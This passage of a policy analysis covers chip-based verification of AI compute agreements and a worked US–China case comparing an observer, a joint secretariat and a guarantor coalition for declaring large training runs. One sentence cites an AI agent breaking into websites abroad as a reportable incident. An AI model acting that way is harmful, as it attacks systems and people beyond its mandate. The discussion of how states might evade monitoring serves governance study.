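The same hardware could support an agreement limited to verification. Owners could run whatever they liked, but other states could ask for proof of what they had run and retaliate if it showed a violation or if the owners refused to provide it. Under an agreement that enforces a set of rules, the chips themselves would block forbidden work for everyone. Aarne and Petrie also consider discretionary enforcement, in which an authority can disable a particular owner's chips by declining to renew their operating licences.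 This could help when a government claims to have lost some chips, because the authority could disable them.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that blocks violations. If chips blocked violations and one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, it could race ahead while its rival's chips continued to obey them. Under a verification agreement, the rival could respond as soon as it noticed, unless the breach was so brief and decisive that no response could come in time, which they considered implausible in 2025. The advantage of blocking is that a government could not leave the agreement overnight, because it would first have to build or obtain chips without the restrictions.

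The system would also be only as reliable as the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices in depth. If a state slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, enough for the hidden cluster in the timeline, the chance that the sample would include at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Older chips without the hardware would still need inspectors. A FLOP limit is also much easier to turn into code than a rule against dangerous use, because the danger often depends on how someone uses the result.

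The main political objection is that whoever writes the rules would gain enormous power. A group of governments could slow down a rival's chips or block AI models they disliked. Baker and colleagues warn about tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Aarne and Petrie similarly propose that a rule change take effect only if every member of a small group of major states or blocs signs it cryptographically. For discretionary enforcement, a licence from any one member could keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree to disable it. Aarne and Petrie also suggest always allowing small amounts of computation.

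Unanimity protects each approver from the others, but it makes rules hard to tighten. The government most willing to accept risk could block every new restriction, and a government that had found a way around the rules could veto the fix. Approvals would have to expire, perhaps every three months, so that everyone kept their chips up to date. If all the approvers had to sign each renewal, one of them could shut down everybody's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules, although a state might secretly use an extension to keep some chips on old rules after agreeing to stricter ones.

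An outside party could hold one of the required signatures. It would then have more power than an observer because it could block a change, but it would not have promised to punish anyone. If the United States and China already had vetoes, the extra signature would mainly protect other countries from rules the two agreed to at those countries' expense.

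## A worked case of a United States–China agreement on large training runs

The United States and China own most of the chips that a compute agreement would cover. They have begun official talks on AI risks, but the talks have not produced a limit on training runs or a duty to declare them. A worked case can show what each government would have to do under such a duty and what an outside party could add.

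### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither offered the other a way to check this.

In September 2026 the two sides held another AI dialogue, this time as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington days later. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

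The channel is closer to a hotline than to monitoring, because each government would use it to warn the other after something had gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no federal law that requires such reports, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and some lack the technical staff for it.

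On 17 November, two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel was probably not working yet. A week earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

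The Shenzhen meeting added little on AI beyond the understanding about humans in military decisions. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly afterwards.

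Neither the September announcement on AI nor the Chinese account of Shenzhen gives an outside party any role. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. But VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Common ground among researchers

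Researchers have gone further than their governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other authors, published their paper on verification. They draw on past cooperation between the two countries and discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

In an agreement on training runs, oversight could mean inspectors who examine records and question staff. Proof could mean cryptographic evidence, such as sealed records of computations that a trusted cluster re-runs. Infrastructure could mean instruments in the data centres or chips. Shih and colleagues treat the three approaches as complementary and warn that the methods vary in maturity.

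An outsider fits most naturally into oversight, where people have to make judgements. However, the paper's abstract mentions no third party. It emphasises doing research that both countries trust and testing ideas with public authorities and companies. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also considered verification a suitable subject for joint research.

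At least one Chinese scholar, Dong, supports safety tests by third parties. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong points out that cryptography can prove facts to an outsider without revealing a model's weights. Chinese law does not yet provide for such third-party tests. As the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

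China has opened sensitive records to American inspectors before. A 2020 American law provided for removing Chinese companies from US stock exchanges if American regulators could not inspect their auditors. In August 2022 the two governments reached a deal, and more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audit files. In December the US regulator said it had received complete access for the first time.

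The deal had no outside verifier, and it worked because Chinese companies wanted to stay listed on American exchanges. Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. This suggests that Beijing may have shielded its most sensitive companies before opening the others to inspection. It could likewise keep its military data centres out of an agreement on training runs.

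China also has experience with an international inspector. The IAEA visits some of its civilian nuclear sites and works alongside two Chinese agencies there. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this arrangement as a precedent for AI. In 2017, the United States, China and the IAEA worked together to replace weapons-grade uranium in a Chinese-built research reactor in Ghana. All three wanted the uranium removed, so the project tested their ability to work together more than their trust in each other.

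### The agreement to design

Daley's article in War on the Rocks describes a specific agreement in which the United States and China would prohibit training runs above a set size unless the developer declared them in advance and accepted monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The agreement would provide warning of large runs without limiting the size of the models developers could train.

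Daley leaves the size open. A plausible choice is 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in a 2023 order by President Biden that required American companies to report large training runs to the US government. (Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) That figure is a hundred times the limit proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in the MIRI draft. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to do that much computation.

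The higher limit makes cheating much easier to detect. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would have to run for more than nine months to reach it, and according to the MIRI draft, intelligence services could probably find a site of that size. A state with a million declared chips would have to divert almost 10% of a month's computation to an undeclared run. A monitor could therefore leave a few per cent unexplained in any month, provided it kept a running total. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to account for 99.9% of the month's computation.

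A cheater would then be more likely to train a model in a known data centre while claiming to serve customers there, so access to known sites would become more important than the search for hidden ones.

The treaty would have to count every stage of training that goes into one model, or developers could split a run into pieces below the threshold. Declarations would also have to arrive before the run starts, because a million chips could finish it in under three days.

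Some Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, so the agreement must require either the host country or China to declare their runs. Daley accepts that a real agreement would need the help of states that host such chips. China may find it most awkward to declare any Nvidia chips that reached it in breach of American export controls. Washington could use a complete inventory to find the smugglers, so Beijing would be tempted to leave those chips out. The United States could promise not to use declarations in this way, though Chinese officials might doubt that the promise would survive a change of president.

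The table compares three versions of this agreement. The preparation times are rough judgements.

| | Neutral observer | Joint secretariat | Guarantor coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Declarations, satellite images and visits by invitation | Chip inventories, records of use and managed access | A verifier's findings and members' own trade records |
| Preparation | About six months | A year for inventories and records, several for sealed evidence | One to three years for laws in each member country, in addition to the verifier's preparation |
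| What each capital learns | Time, place and size of the other's declared runs | Also the other's total capacity and how much of it is busy | Also how much of the other's supply depends on coalition members |
| Likeliest failure | It misses a run at a known site | One side blocks a request for access | Members do not act |
| First sign | A model appears that the declared runs cannot explain | Unanswered requests pile up | Members seek exemptions before any breach |

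To compare them, suppose a company has 100,000 chips at a site, in either country, that is officially used to answer users' questions. On 1 March the company switches the chips to an undeclared training run, which passes 10²⁶ FLOP on 30 March.

### With a neutral observer

The observer could have a small office in each capital. It would publish the declarations, compare them with satellite images of data centres and visit sites when their owners invited it. It would need no new hardware, so it could start within months of a deal.

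This observer would probably miss the March run. From above, the building would look the same as before, and its total power use might not change enough to attract attention. The observer would rely largely on what the company said about itself, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

The first clue might come months later, when the company released a model that seemed too capable for the runs it had declared. Even this would be ambiguous, because a better algorithm could also explain the model's capability. The observer could ask how the company had trained the model and, if the company refused to answer, publish that fact. By then, the other government would have lost the warning that the agreement was supposed to give it.

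The observer would be more useful with companies that intend to comply. By visiting a declared site, the observer could confirm that a large training cluster existed there and that the company had announced the run on time. Several such visits would give both governments some evidence that declarations were usually reliable, a modest benefit that neither has now.

Both governments would have to allow outside evaluators new access. China would have to create a right of access. The United States could not rely on Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing promises to admit some evaluators, because those promises do not cover other American developers. Chinese officials would probably worry that the observer's staff were collecting information for Western intelligence services. American officials would worry more that China would show the observer only harmless sites, and that allies would trust the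 observer's reports of compliance too much.

Switzerland and Singapore are plausible candidates. Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute has helped test a Google model. But Singapore needs American licences for advanced chips, which gives Washington leverage over it. Britain has more technical capacity than either, since its AI Security Institute has a budget of nearly $90 million, about six times that of its American counterpart, according to Delo. However, China would have to accept an observer from one of America's closest allies, and a British report that cleared the United States would persuade few people in Beijing.

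A team drawn from several national institutes might be easier to accept. IFP recommends that countries with such institutes jointly build the technical capacity for verification. This would give the United States and China more people to choose from.

### With a joint technical secretariat

If Daley's secretariat reviewed the records of chip use weekly, it could notice around 8 March that the site was handling far less customer traffic than before while its chips were still busy. The run would by then be about a quarter of the way to the threshold.

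The secretariat would then have about three weeks to find out why. If American and Chinese co-directors both had to approve a visit, the host country's director could delay it until the run was over. If the visit instead happened automatically within five days unless both directors cancelled it, there would be time to intervene. The company could also forge its records, so the secretariat would eventually need sealed evidence as well as logs.

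A secretariat with this much access would take longer to prepare than an observer. Sealed evidence might take the few years that Harack and colleagues estimate, but inventories and ordinary records could come sooner. After the 2022 deal on audits, American inspectors started work within weeks because the files already existed and the inspectors knew how to read them. Large data centres also keep records of chip use, but companies use different formats and nobody has trained inspectors to compare them. A year therefore seems a reasonable estimate for setting up a basic version of the secretariat.

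Washington would mainly fear that Chinese companies would copy the output of American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, in The Straits Times, reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in September. Chinese companies could learn from notice of a large American run when to expect a new model to copy. The secretariat could reduce this risk by withholding the developer's name until the model came out, though there are so few large data centres that the location might reveal the developer.

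Beijing has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up. A duty to declare would not slow its developers directly, but Washington could use the records to learn which export controls were failing and which Chinese sites to target next. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so Chinese officials would have good reason to expect it to use the records this way.

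Daley adds that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better AI software would expose more violations but also more of each country's plans, so the inspected government might demand less access. Opponents at home could cite any remaining uncertainty to demand more from the other side. The two governments could limit this by agreeing in advance on what software the secretariat may run and how long it may keep the records. Deleting records early would protect secrets but make a slow violation harder to reconstruct.

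Disagreements in a secretariat should show up before a crisis. Suppose the secretariat waited an average of five days for answers to its requests in the first year and 40 days in the second. Both governments could see that the arrangement was failing without either accusing the other of cheating. Publishing that average would expose almost no technical information.

The United States and China would have to supply most of the specialists, but third countries could provide the officials who break ties. If the agreement covered data centres in Singapore and Malaysia that Chinese companies use, those two countries would have to take part anyway.

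### With a guarantor coalition

A coalition would act on the findings of a verifier such as the secretariat. The coalition's most useful members would be countries that could threaten to stop supplying the violator's chip industry, mainly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

In the March case, the coalition could not stop the run. Even if the verifier reported in early April and deliveries stopped that week, the company would already have the model and the chips. The coalition would have to rely on the threat of future shortages to deter the company's government from allowing the run.

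These countries would find it especially difficult to threaten the United States. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops, the Netherlands on NATO, and Taiwan on American weapons. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, but it builds part of their light source in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by withholding components.

The same countries could act against China more easily, but they already withhold much of their best equipment from it. Taiwan's role is a further problem because China claims the island. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen to "do the right thing" on the issue, according to Xinhua. Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign an agreement that named Taiwan as a guarantor, but without Taiwan the coalition would lose its most important chip producer.

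Acting together makes the threat less credible still. In the earlier example of a large temptation, deterrence required a potential cheater to believe there was an 81% chance that the guarantor would act. If a penalty works only when five countries all carry it out, and each decides independently, each must be about 96% likely to act, because

0.96⁵ ≈ 0.81.

It is hard to name one ally that is 96% likely to cut off the United States, let alone five.

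Countries that depend less on either power, such as India or Brazil, might be freer to act, but they supply little that either country's AI industry needs. They could hold deposits that each side would forfeit after a breach, but the deposits would have to be enormous. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Trump said after Shenzhen that he could accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Even if only $2 trillion were at stake, a $10 billion deposit would be half a per cent of that.

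China would see a coalition of American allies as existing export controls written into a treaty, and the United States would fear that the promise gave foreign governments power over its most important industry. Either fear might prevent an agreement. If both governments signed anyway, it might be because they did not expect the coalition to act.

A serious guarantor would show it early by passing a law that stopped deliveries automatically and by telling its own exporters to prepare for losses. If members instead exempted their largest contracts, or required a new vote after every finding, a potential cheater could reasonably discount the threat before anyone had broken the agreement.

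A promise to help the injured side might be more believable than a promise to punish the violator, because allies could keep it without confronting a great power. Members could agree, for example, to share information on the new model's abilities and to help fix weaknesses it might exploit in computer systems. This would not hurt the violator much, and China would benefit less than the United States because it has fewer allies with advanced AI expertise.

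### Why the leader might refuse

All three versions require the state that is ahead to give notice of its largest training runs. Trump gave the case against this in September, when he claimed an American lead of at least a year and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Daley replies that warning is worth having when no lead is certain to last, both sides expect development to continue, and both expect to lose more from an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise than they would have gained from secrecy. Even the leader then benefits from warning, because the next surprise might come from the other side.

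A simple calculation shows how much depends on the leader's beliefs. Suppose timely warning of a secret Chinese run would save the United States 100 units of emergency spending and disruption. American intelligence alone would give that warning 30% of the time, and the joint secretariat would raise this to 70%. If *s* is the chance that China attempts such a run, the secretariat is worth

(0.7 − 0.3) × *s* × 100 = 40*s*.

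If the United States would lose 10 from the disclosures required of it, it should join when *s* is above 25%. A government that thinks the two countries are level might put *s* at 50% and value the secretariat at 20. One that believes China is far behind might put *s* at 20%, in which case it would value the secretariat at only 8 and refuse to join.

The prospect of a permanent lead has a much larger effect. Suppose disclosure also carried a 5% risk of losing a permanent American lead worth 1,000. The expected loss from disclosure would rise from 10 to 60, while the secretariat would be worth at most 40 even if China were certain to attempt a secret run, so the reply fails in this case. Fear that China might get a permanent lead first would make warning more valuable, but a government that thinks it is well ahead will give that possibility little weight.

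The American lead may not be that secure. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, according to The Straits Times, but that does not show how far behind its models are. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, an American government that feels safe today may want warning later, when China has less reason to give it.

A neutral observer would give less warning but also reveal less. If it raised the chance of timely warning only from 30% to 40%, a government that put *s* at 20% would value it at 2 and accept it only if the harm from the disclosures was less than 2. The harm might be that small, because American companies already announce many of their large data centres and new models, so a public list of declared runs would give Beijing fairly little information that it could not find anyway.
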